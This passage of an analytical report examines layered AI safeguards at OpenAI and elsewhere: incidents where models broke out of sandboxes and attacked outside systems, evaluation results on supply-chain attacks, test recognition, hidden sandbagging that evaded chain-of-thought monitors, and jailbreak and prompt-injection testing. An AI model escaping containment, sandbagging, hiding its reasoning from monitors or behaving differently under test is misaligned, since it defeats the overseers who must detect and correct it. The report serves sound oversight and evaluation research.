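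Either improvement would be hard to prove. About 15,000 realistic tasks in a row without a harmful attempt would give 95 per cent confidence in the first, provided the model behaved in the tests as it does in real use. OpenAI accepts that this condition is a problem. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* reports the company's finding that more capable models notice signs of an artificial test and change their behaviour. OpenAI recommends combining fixed tests with observation of real use and AI agents that search for violations. Developers are coming to rely more on alignment at the point where the evidence for it is hardest to interpret.

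Outside assessors may soon supply some of the missing measurements. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring separately during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether the existing safeguards would detect this. Apollo's question is particularly useful because it concerns how well the other layers work when alignment has failed.

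### Guidelines for training

OpenAI published its first guidelines for training safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

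The technical advice, as The Indian Express summarises it, covers the three layers of the running example:

- For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat on tasks, clean their training data with AI agents and manual checks, and track whether models recognise that they are in a test.
- For containment, they should invest heavily in sandboxes and the systems that host them, and use partly trained models to look for gaps.
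- For monitoring, they should watch agents live, accept false alarms in order to catch most bad actions, alert a person on duty and pause the run automatically. They should also keep records that nobody can alter.

The guidelines ask for work on every layer and do not cover deployment, where OpenAI relies less on containment.

One recommendation is that the automated graders that decide what to reward in training should not see a model's chain of thought. A developer that follows it gives up a possible signal for alignment training to keep monitoring useful. A grader that could read the chain of thought might penalise any reasoning that mentions cheating, and the model might then learn either to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it. In the second case, alignment scores would improve, but the monitor would lose its best source of information. A developer that judged alignment training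 only by test scores would be tempted to let graders read the chain of thought.

In the earlier calculations, a dollar spent on one layer left the strength of the others unchanged, but the wrong kind of investment in alignment could directly weaken monitoring. Leaving the chain of thought out of grading reduces that danger, but it doesn't guarantee that the written reasoning is honest.

### Who can stop a run

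Since November, the guidelines have had a technical counterpart called Control Room, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. This central system gives each research job an identity number and checks it before allowing a model to produce output. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests.

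OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has an internal Safety Advisory Group recommend which safeguards the company needs before deployment. The company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, so these arrangements may change.

Under such rules, a recommended safeguard needs the support of two groups, and the leaders can refuse it on their own, which makes it easier to do without the safeguard. If several senior reviewers could each veto a training run, the run would need everyone's support, so it would be harder to go ahead without a safeguard.

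More vetoes also give each reviewer a reason to rely on the others, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose one reviewer working alone would stop 80 per cent of unsafe runs. Three equally careful reviewers would stop 99.2 per cent if their mistakes were independent. If each caught only 40 per cent because they relied on the others, the three together would stop 78.4 per cent, slightly fewer than one careful reviewer. The extra vetoes would therefore be useless only if reviewers became much less careful. Shared mistakes are probably a greater concern, because all three may read the same document, written by the team that wants to start the run.

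Adding reviewers also increases false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe runs, three will block 27 per cent between them. Researchers will complain, and reviewers may respond by becoming less strict.

A company could make one senior person responsible for containment, another for monitoring and a third for alignment, and require each to confirm that their layer meets a standard by itself. The person responsible for monitoring could then not use a strong sandbox to excuse a weak monitor. Someone would also have to be responsible for failures that the layers share, since each of the three could honestly approve their own layer and miss a cause that disables all the layers. Holding managers accountable for the result afterwards helps only if the company records what each of them knew when they approved the run.

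### Repairs to a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, in the first half of that year, the company gave some staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods, then withdrew access when the model kept evading restrictions. Earlier models had usually stopped at a barrier, but this one kept trying, and once spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox. The existing tests had not revealed this behaviour.

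OpenAI then strengthened several safeguards together. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The company improved alignment even though it was adding a monitor, and the failure of one layer led to work on the others. This is the fourth outcome described at the start, in which layering either doesn't reduce investment in each safeguard or increases it.

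OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor. OpenAI gives no percentages. It also based both the new tests and the recreated situations on failures it already knew about, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

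OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately strict. It has since tuned them to interrupt staff less often and says this has not weakened them. That is true if the monitor misses no more harmful sessions than before. Suppose the strict version stopped 95 of 100 harmful sessions and wrongly interrupted 200 legitimate ones. If the tuned version wrongly interrupts only 50 and still stops 95, it is an improvement, but if it stops only 85, OpenAI has given up some protection to interrupt staff less. OpenAI could check by running both versions on the same sessions.

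### The July incident

In July, other OpenAI models broke out of isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full hacking abilities. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated independently.

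Reducing some safeguards meant that more depended on containment. Suppose a model's refusals and the blocking safeguards normally stop nine in ten harmful attempts. If testers remove them, ten times as many attempts reach containment, so a sandbox that is strong enough for ordinary use can be too weak for a test of dangerous abilities. The incident shows that a developer has to reconsider every layer's strength when it switches one off. It does not show that OpenAI neglected containment because it trusted the other layers, since it had deliberately weakened some of them.

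After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI halted certain jobs that could run code or reach the internet, then introduced stricter sandboxes, isolated networks and continuous security tests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also expanded its monitoring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes automated investigators that follow a model's reasoning and tool use. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the job stops.

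### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in its network isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job, much longer than the 30 minutes in the August rule. Staff may at first have thought the alert was a false alarm, or the rule may not have covered this incident.

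Containment failed here but monitoring worked, so the second layer limited the damage. But stopping took so long that the company benefited much less from its monitor than it could have.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent places. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the models had no internet access when training resumed. In November the company announced Control Room, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic monitor gives that instruction, so Control Room does not shorten the time staff take to decide. The automatic stop that OpenAI now uses when it detects an internet connection should help reduce that delay.

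| Layer | After the July incident | After the September incident |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | guidelines on rewards and training data, published in late September | stronger evidence of alignment required throughout training |
| Containment | stricter sandboxes, isolated networks, continuous attack tests | blocks in two independent places, training without internet access |
| Monitoring and response | wider monitoring of reasoning and tool use, 30-minute rule | Control Room |

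Each change followed an incident but was not necessarily a response to it. For instance, OpenAI may have been planning Control Room before September. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* links the August changes to both the Hugging Face incident and the hacking ability of the upcoming Astra model.

OpenAI strengthened monitoring in August and still strengthened containment again in September and October. The repairs do not show how many people or how much money each layer gained, and some of the engineers may have come from other safety work.

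The repairs also don't show that OpenAI had previously invested too little. In the earlier e^(−x) example with one layer, the best budget rises from 6.9 million to 9.2 million if the developer learns that accidents are ten times as likely as it thought. The developer should therefore spend more after an accident even if its original budget was reasonable given what it knew. Evidence of underinvestment would have to come from before July, such as a warning that managers dismissed or a cheap test that nobody ran.

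InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said it had decided to do so independently of any safety incidents. A pause that no incident prompted would be easier to interpret as planned investment. Six weeks is a significant loss of time if competitors keep training. But a delay gives every safety team more time, so it does not show whether Anthropic wanted to strengthen alignment, containment or monitoring.

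### Making monitoring a condition of progress

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass certain capability levels. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, suggests that the requirements for passing the first level should focus on monitorability. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), this is because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

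OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, allows deployment if the safeguards together leave an acceptable level of risk. Under that test, strong containment can make up for a weak monitor. A separate requirement for monitorability would prevent this by setting a minimum standard.

The framework's three levels of loss-of-control risk give a reason to single out monitoring. A model at the second level can evade monitoring of its chain of thought, and at the third, monitoring cannot reliably detect whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory. If they are roughly right, a developer that holds its monitoring budget constant will get less protection from it with each new generation of models, while the damage a failure could do increases.

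A requirement for one layer could still weaken the others. Suppose a developer has 20 million to spend on two layers, and each fails with probability 1/(1+x), where x is the millions spent on it. Spending 10 million on each gives a 0.0083 risk that both fail. If a rule requires 15 million for monitoring and the developer takes the extra 5 million from containment, the risk rises to 0.0104. If the developer adds 5 million to its budget instead, the risk falls to 0.0057. A regulator that imposed the rule would therefore also need to check whether spending on containment had fallen.

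Monitorability also depends on the model being watched. Adding staff or buying a better monitoring model does little good if the watched model hides its intentions. Developers therefore have to protect monitorability during training, for instance by not showing graders the chain of thought. They can also develop monitors that don't need written reasoning. OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists work on classifiers that read a model's internal activity to interrupt bad behaviour as it happens. Such a classifier might still work when the written reasoning is misleading, but a model that learned to disguise both its reasoning and its internal activity would evade both kinds of monitor.

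The proposal's weakest part may be its measure of capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. OpenAI calculates its published scores with its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable through better reasoning without passing the perplexity threshold, and monitoring would then be required only if the other evaluations detected the improvement.

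### Competing explanations

Growing model capability is the explanation for weakening safeguards that has the best direct support. OpenAI's long-running model got past a sandbox that earlier models had given up trying to get past. A sandbox can weaken this way without anyone becoming careless or cutting its budget. But OpenAI chooses which models to train and knows that they are becoming more capable, so this explanation doesn't show that the company was right to let the sandbox weaken.

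Technical difficulty is a related explanation. OpenAI's tests missed the long-running model's behaviour, and the company says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone. More money might not quickly solve either problem. Even in a company that divides its budget sensibly, layers that nobody knows how to strengthen will look underfunded next to those that improve with more spending. This may be one reason so many of the visible repairs after July involved sandboxes, networks and emergency stops, which engineers already know how to build.

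Competitive pressure would affect every layer, especially those that slow down research or annoy customers. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it does not know whether rivals follow similar standards. It also says, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, that the stronger evidence it now requires will slow releases. The company has an interest in emphasising these burdens because it is asking for common rules, but the pause did stop valuable work for 11 days. ITPro reports that California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's culture puts growth and rapid development before safety, and cites 80 incidents as signs of a loss of control. Even if these allegations are true, they would not show that having several layers made the neglect worse.

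Competition can also increase spending on safeguards that protect a company's business. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defences against people who try to recover a model's hidden reasoning and use it to train their own. In an internal test, attackers succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. OpenAI presents this as a safety measure, since a copied model may lack the original's protections. The defences also keep competitors from copying an expensive product, so OpenAI would have reason to pay for them even if it cared only about profit. This one example does not show that companies generally favour safeguards that protect their business, but comparing commercially useful layers with purely protective ones would be a good test of whether they do.

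Of the explanations, complacency connects most directly to layering. The commentator thezvi writes in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* that "we have become numb", and that people now expect models to be misaligned and respond only when this causes a practical problem for a planned deployment. He welcomes the new monitoring and OpenAI's openness about it. But he worries that a model that is still inclined to get around its restrictions has a basic alignment problem, and that better memory for instructions only makes incidents less frequent. If monitoring makes such a model tolerable to use, the company has less reason to solve the underlying problem.

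OpenAI's conduct gives some evidence against a strong version of this view. It withdrew access to the long-running model and worked on alignment while building the monitor. It also stopped training in September, although that incident is not known to have caused serious damage. But thezvi's argument is about what kind of alignment work a company does, and a list of repairs cannot settle that. A company could train away each failure its monitor finds, report progress every time, and never fund the slower research that might prevent the next one. Records of the company's decisions about that research would help show whether anyone asked for more of it, and whether managers refused because the monitor was catching the failures.

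## How evaluation reports could reveal a weakening layer

Outsiders can see some test results, but they rarely see the decisions that would show whether managers cut one safeguard because they trusted another. Developers publish results in system cards, the documents released with most major models, and government institutes publish some of their own tests. These reports can reveal a weakening layer only if they give results for each layer separately, because in a combined score an improvement in one layer can hide the decline of another.

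### How a steady score can hide a weaker layer

Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, and a filter blocks 90 per cent of its harmful answers to the rest. On average, 0.5 requests in 100 succeed. Now suppose the next version of the model refuses only 90, but an improved filter blocks 95 per cent. The success rate is still 0.5 in 100, so a report that gives only the combined score of 99.5 per cent shows no change. If the filter then breaks down, ten requests in 100 succeed, compared with five for the earlier model.

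A combined score is still the best measure of how safe people are while every layer works. But it reveals little about what happens when a layer fails, which defence in depth is meant to handle.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a combined score of this kind from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. With its safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio counted blocks together with replies that avoided the question, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from the filters and how much from the model.

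### What a report would need for each layer

To show whether a layer is weakening, a report would need five kinds of information about it:

- Standalone strength: test results with the other layers off.
- Joint failures: how many test attempts beat each layer alone, and how many beat both.
- Repeated tests: results for successive versions of the model on the same tasks, with the same grading and the same computing budget. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that raising the limit on computing power changes how capable a model appears.
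- Resources: the money, staff and computing power spent on the layer, and the useful work lost to it. Testers can estimate the lost work by counting how many harmless requests the layer blocks.
- Relaxed rules: any new exception, wider permission or less sensitive alarm since the last report, and the reason for it.

OpenAI has published one result in nearly the right form. Its testers gave models office tasks with opportunities to do unintended damage, such as making an unauthorised purchase. They ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when the model must stop and ask the user for approval.

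| | Runs with unintended harm, no policy | Runs with unintended harm, policy added | Harm prevented by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% | 10.8 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% | 0.4 points |

If OpenAI had published only the results with the policy, readers would have seen harm fall from 8.0 to 3.0 per cent but not what caused the improvement. The full table shows that the model's own behaviour improved so much that the policy now adds little. The two safeguards are substitutes here, so OpenAI could reasonably stop spending much on refining the policy. Removing the policy would be riskier, because it might still matter if Astra behaves worse in real offices than in simulated ones.

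### Tests with the outer safeguards off

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a test of how OpenAI's models behave when some of their outer safeguards are missing. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

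AISI gave the models difficult cybersecurity problems in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the responses to the tested model's actions, so it could not reach any real system. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity, were off. The test therefore mainly measured the model's own restraint, which is part of the alignment layer.

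The rise from 6.3 to 29.2 per cent is consistent with a weakening layer. Reduced investment could have caused it, if OpenAI relied on its classifiers and monitors and did less to train restraint into the model. But OpenAI's own tests, which it also ran without the outer safeguards, showed more restraint, not less.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer that had refused permission | 5% | 0% |
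| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack in AISI's simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first three rows are hard to reconcile with general neglect of alignment, but OpenAI may still have neglected the particular situation that AISI created.

Greater capability is another explanation, since a model completes an attack only if it tries and is able to. Irregular, a company that tests AI hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* average success rates of 59 per cent for Astra and 27 per cent for Sol on long hacking scenarios. If those rates also applied in AISI's simulation, Sol would have tried in about 23 per cent of runs and Astra in about half, or roughly twice as often. Astra's greater skill would account for the rest of the rise.

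The difference in skill may have been larger than that. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run of a later AISI test, and Sol failed every time. If the supply-chain attack was almost as far beyond Sol's ability, capability could explain most of the gap. AISI could separate the two causes by publishing how often each model started an attack and how often it finished one.

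The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. AISI called this the main limitation of its results and found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated. The measured rate could be too high if a model attacked more freely than it would in real use because it thought nothing was real, or too low if it behaved better than usual because it suspected it was being graded.

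Even if Astra attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation, that belief could be wrong. AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. AISI also had its own incident in 2026, when AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet during ten of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took the other two.

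Small changes to the instructions can affect results more than a change of model. In results OpenAI published in the system card in early September, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. That is a thirtyfold difference for one model, while Sol and Astra differed less than fivefold in the later report. If testers reword a task between versions, the effect of the new wording could easily hide any change in the layer.

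### A hypothetical comparison between fields

A better design would compare a field that gained a safeguard with one that did not. For example, a developer might add an output filter for biology only. Testers would measure how often the model itself refuses harmful requests before the filter is added, and again afterward with the filter turned off.

| Field | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change |
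|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, filter added | 95% | 88% | −7 points |
| Another field, no filter | 94% | 93% | −1 point |

The other field shows what might have happened in biology without the filter. Subtracting its one-point fall from the seven-point fall in biology leaves six points that may be due to the filter. Researchers compared US states that had passed seat-belt laws with states that had not in the same way.

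To call the six points an effect of the filter, researchers would have to assume several things:

- Refusals in biology would also have fallen by one point without the filter. Older versions could help check this. If biology had already been losing two points more per version than the other field, only four of the six points would be left to explain.
- Nothing else changed in biology alone, such as the company's policy on which questions the model should refuse.
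- The filter had no influence on the other field. If staff became careless about refusals everywhere, as parents may have done with medicines that had no safety cap, six points would be too low. If engineers moved from biology to the other field and kept its score up, six points would be too high.
- Both versions faced the same requests and the same graders.
- The difference is too large to be chance. With 1,000 separate requests behind each of the four scores, the margin of error is about three points either way. With 100 requests, it is about ten points, and the whole difference could be luck.

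Even if every assumption held, the result would not prove that the developer had spent less on refusals. It might have spent the same amount training the model to refuse fewer borderline questions, because the filter would now catch the worst answers. That would still be lower investment, since the developer would be giving up less product performance. The developer might also have taught the model to answer dangerous questions in a safe, general way, which a test that counts only refusals would record as a decline. Or it might have spent more than before, but on a model that was harder to train.

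The weaker refusals might not make the public less safe either. Before the change, five requests in 100 got through. Afterwards, 12 get past the model, so the overall risk falls if the filter stops more than seven of them. If it stops nine in ten of them, about one request in 100 succeeds. The filter could do much worse if it tends to miss the same requests that the model misses.

#### A real case that resembles it

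OpenAI's biology results for three successive models show a smaller dip. The company introduced activation classifiers, which read a model's internal activity, when it released GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores below are for the models alone.

| Biology requests | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most severe: safe response | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Useful for both good and harm: safe response | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
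| Harmless: not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

Safe responses fell by 1.5 points when OpenAI added the classifiers, but Sol also stopped refusing many harmless questions. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI made the model less likely to refuse. It may have felt free to do so because of the new classifiers, though we can't tell that from the scores. OpenAI kept the classifiers for Astra, whose safe responses rose well above the original level, so the model layer did not keep weakening.

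OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training) cover fields that could be compared. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the share of attacks the model resisted fell from 11.5 to 5.8 per cent for high-risk biology and rose from 38.0 to 48.3 per cent for severe violence. OpenAI describes the new classifiers as protection for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so violence can roughly represent a field without them. Relative to violence, resistance in biology fell by 16 points. Comparing severe biology with moderate violence instead gives a relative fall of about one point. Resistance rose in cybersecurity, which also gained the classifiers.

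The jailbreak scores are a poor basis for the comparison. Attacking models had designed the prompts to beat OpenAI's past models, so the differences between GPT-5.5 and Sol may depend largely on which of them the attacking models had targeted.

### What current reports disclose

OpenAI discloses most about the model's own behaviour. The Astra system card includes tests of refusals, jailbreaks and respect for restrictions, many of them run without the product's surrounding safeguards. It also compares Astra with earlier models on the same tests, which is more useful than comparing it with scores copied from old cards.

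OpenAI reports the end-to-end performance of its two-stage filter system. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a second model decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI also says it trains the model's biology refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". That is sensible, but only a count of the requests that get past both the refusals and the filters would show whether it works. OpenAI probably has much of the necessary data, because it told outside attackers which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.

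#### Monitoring scores that went down

In one monitoring test, OpenAI told models to fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that could read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate failures, but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. The monitor did much worse on its own with Astra because Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to attack an off-limits system, a monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every successful attack.

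OpenAI released Astra despite the decline, and said better alignment results made it confident in doing so. This is a published case of a developer using strength in one layer to justify accepting weakness in another. However, OpenAI did not cut back on monitoring. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says the company extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". It also says the company will not accept further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, but gives no figure for the limit.

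The weaker monitoring may also have made Astra look better than it was in one of the alignment results. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and, by judging the models' chains of thought, found 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. If, hypothetically, the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42 per cent of Astra's, each model would have seriously misbehaved about 81 times. The tests that checked the models' actions directly also favoured Astra, but the example shows why a report on alignment should state how well its monitor detects misbehaviour in each version.

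#### The thinner parts of the record

In the system card, OpenAI describes its containment mostly in words, covering isolation and testing but giving no rate of successful escapes. AISI introduced a public test of sandbox escape in March 2026. Developers could use it to publish a result for each model, and the results would be comparable if they kept the sandbox the same.

Reports contain equally little information about resources. One part of OpenAI's automated attack testing used computing equivalent to an estimated 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years, on one A100, a common AI chip. The figure excludes the computing used by the attackers, and OpenAI says newer attackers find more with the same amount of computing, so a smaller number next year could mean either less effort or better methods.

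OpenAI does disclose some relaxed rules and their effects. With the extra access OpenAI grants to approved cybersecurity defenders, Astra completes 92 per cent of requests to demonstrate that a software flaw is exploitable, up from 2.4 per cent. The company also lists gaps in its monitoring. For example, it checks some requests but cannot connect them into a full record or pause them automatically. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and promises to acknowledge this publicly. That promise does not cover ordinary changes, such as making an alarm less sensitive.

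| Subject | Published for GPT-6 Astra | Missing or not comparable over time |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own behaviour | tests with outer safeguards off, with earlier models alongside | scores from earlier cards are not comparable |
| Filters | performance of the two-stage system | how often the filters catch what the model lets through |
| Monitoring | detection rates in staged tests | detection rate in real use |
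| Containment | description of isolation and testing | escape rate for each version |
| Joint failures | some tests of the model and safeguards together | number of attempts that beat each layer and both |
| Resources | computing used for part of the attack testing | spending and staff for each layer |
| Relaxed rules | wider access for approved users, some monitoring gaps | full record of changed thresholds and exceptions |

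Government reports usually describe safeguards as a whole. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours with a later generation of models. The department does not say how much each layer contributed to this roughly 40-fold improvement, but AISI has begun to test single layers. In 2026 it reported on attacks against developers' internal monitors and on removing dangerous material from the training data of biological models.

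Bengio and colleagues chart a similar measure across companies, the success rate of attacks that use specially written inputs to get past safeguards. The rate has been falling slightly, but attackers still succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. The figures come from developers and were taken shortly after each model's release, so they can't show whether a company let a model's safeguards weaken later.

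### Why a change in score can mislead

Developers keep replacing their tests, often for good reasons. OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models almost always passed. It is also retiring two biology tests. If a layer already passes a test every time, the test can't show further improvement, and the layer can lose some of its safety margin without failing any questions.

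A developer can link an old test to a new one by running both on at least one model. Suppose a monitor caught 90 per cent of attacks on last year's test and this year's version catches 80 per cent on a harder one. If last year's monitor catches 75 per cent on the harder test, this year's monitor is better. Without that result, a reader would probably think it was worse. OpenAI reruns older models in this way, but warns that the versions it reruns may be newer than the ones it originally released.

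Reporting how much effort a result took also helps. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had identical scores on AISI's simulated network because both solved it in every completed run, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6. A defence that delayed attackers for almost two days now delays them for less than one, which matters if staff need that time to notice the attack.

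#### Models that recognise tests

Astra seems to recognise tests more often than earlier models. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

OpenAI tried to correct for this in its replay of coding tasks by leaving out every case in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This helps, but a model could recognise a test without saying so. AISI found a similar problem with cheating. Every model it checked tried to cheat, and many did so without any sign of it in their chain of thought.

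#### Selective publication

A company can run many tests and publish only the flattering results. Suppose a layer has not changed, and its score on each of 20 tests goes up or down slightly by chance. About ten scores will go up, and a report containing only those ten would make the layer appear to have improved. OpenAI has published poor monitoring results and AISI's findings, which suggests that it does not simply hide bad news, but readers still can't tell what it left out. A developer could remove much of the doubt by listing its tests before it trains a model and later reporting every result.

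#### Training to the metric

Once a score matters for a release, engineers have a reason to train for it. OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra against prompt injection and to test it. The failure rate on the company's test fell 18-fold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. On attacks collected by Gray Swan, an outside firm, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded fell roughly threefold, from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent.

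The two measures differ, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI trained to its own test. If we assume that attempts are independent and convert Gray Swan's figures to a failure rate per attempt, the improvement is about 3.5 times, still far below 18 times. The layer has probably become stronger, but by less than the company's test alone suggests.

Testers can guard against this by keeping some attacks out of training. Attackers that OpenAI had not used in training wrote half the prompts in its jailbreak tests, and Astra resisted more than 90 per cent of attacks in every field. AISI's simulation was a tougher check because an outside team built it around a kind of failure seen in real incidents. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in that simulation, although it never attacked the off-limits systems in OpenAI's test.

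### Outside evaluators and the risks of disclosure

An evaluator with continuing access could keep a secret set of tests and run it on every version of a model. Before and after the developer adds a safeguard, the evaluator could test each layer with the others off, then test them all together. It could also repeat the tests between releases, when the developer may adjust thresholds without publishing a new system card.

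Short testing periods are much less useful. Apollo had three days to test Astra. AISI ran out of time for some of its work on monitoring and could not test whether Astra evades monitors while carrying out tasks. AISI had also planned to use summaries of the model's reasoning for monitoring, but up to 80 per cent of them were missing in long simulated attacks.

Longer testing can find joint failures that a quick test would miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought other protections made these weaknesses useless to an attacker. After further work, it combined them with a method for hijacking the AI agent and got past the protections about half the time. A report based on the first assessment would have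 overstated how well those protections worked.

Outside testing has its own weaknesses. OpenAI describes its agreements with the two institutes as voluntary, so an evaluator might soften its criticism to keep its access. Switching off safeguards can also be dangerous, as AISI's incident showed. Measuring a layer's strength doesn't tell an evaluator what the company spent on it, unless the company also shares its budgets.

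Companies have a reasonable objection to publishing everything. A table showing that the biology filter is strong but the model's refusals are weak could lead attackers to concentrate on the filter. As in the earlier example of adaptive attackers, the whole set can be much easier to beat when attackers know more about each layer. OpenAI keeps a fuller internal report on its safeguards and publishes only a summary, partly because some details could help attackers.

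Much of the useful information would give attackers little help, however. The public does not need to know the wording of successful attacks or the threshold that triggers an alarm. A company could index each layer's miss rate to 100 for the first version and publish only the index for later versions. A rise to 130 would mean 30 per cent more misses on the same test. Evaluators bound by confidentiality could check the underlying figures and state publicly whether they match the published index.

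Even with this compromise, attackers could tell from a sharp rise in one number which layer had weakened. The company could repair the layer before publishing, as software firms often do with security flaws, but it would need a deadline. Without one, a company that saw no commercial reason to make the repair could keep the decline secret indefinitely.
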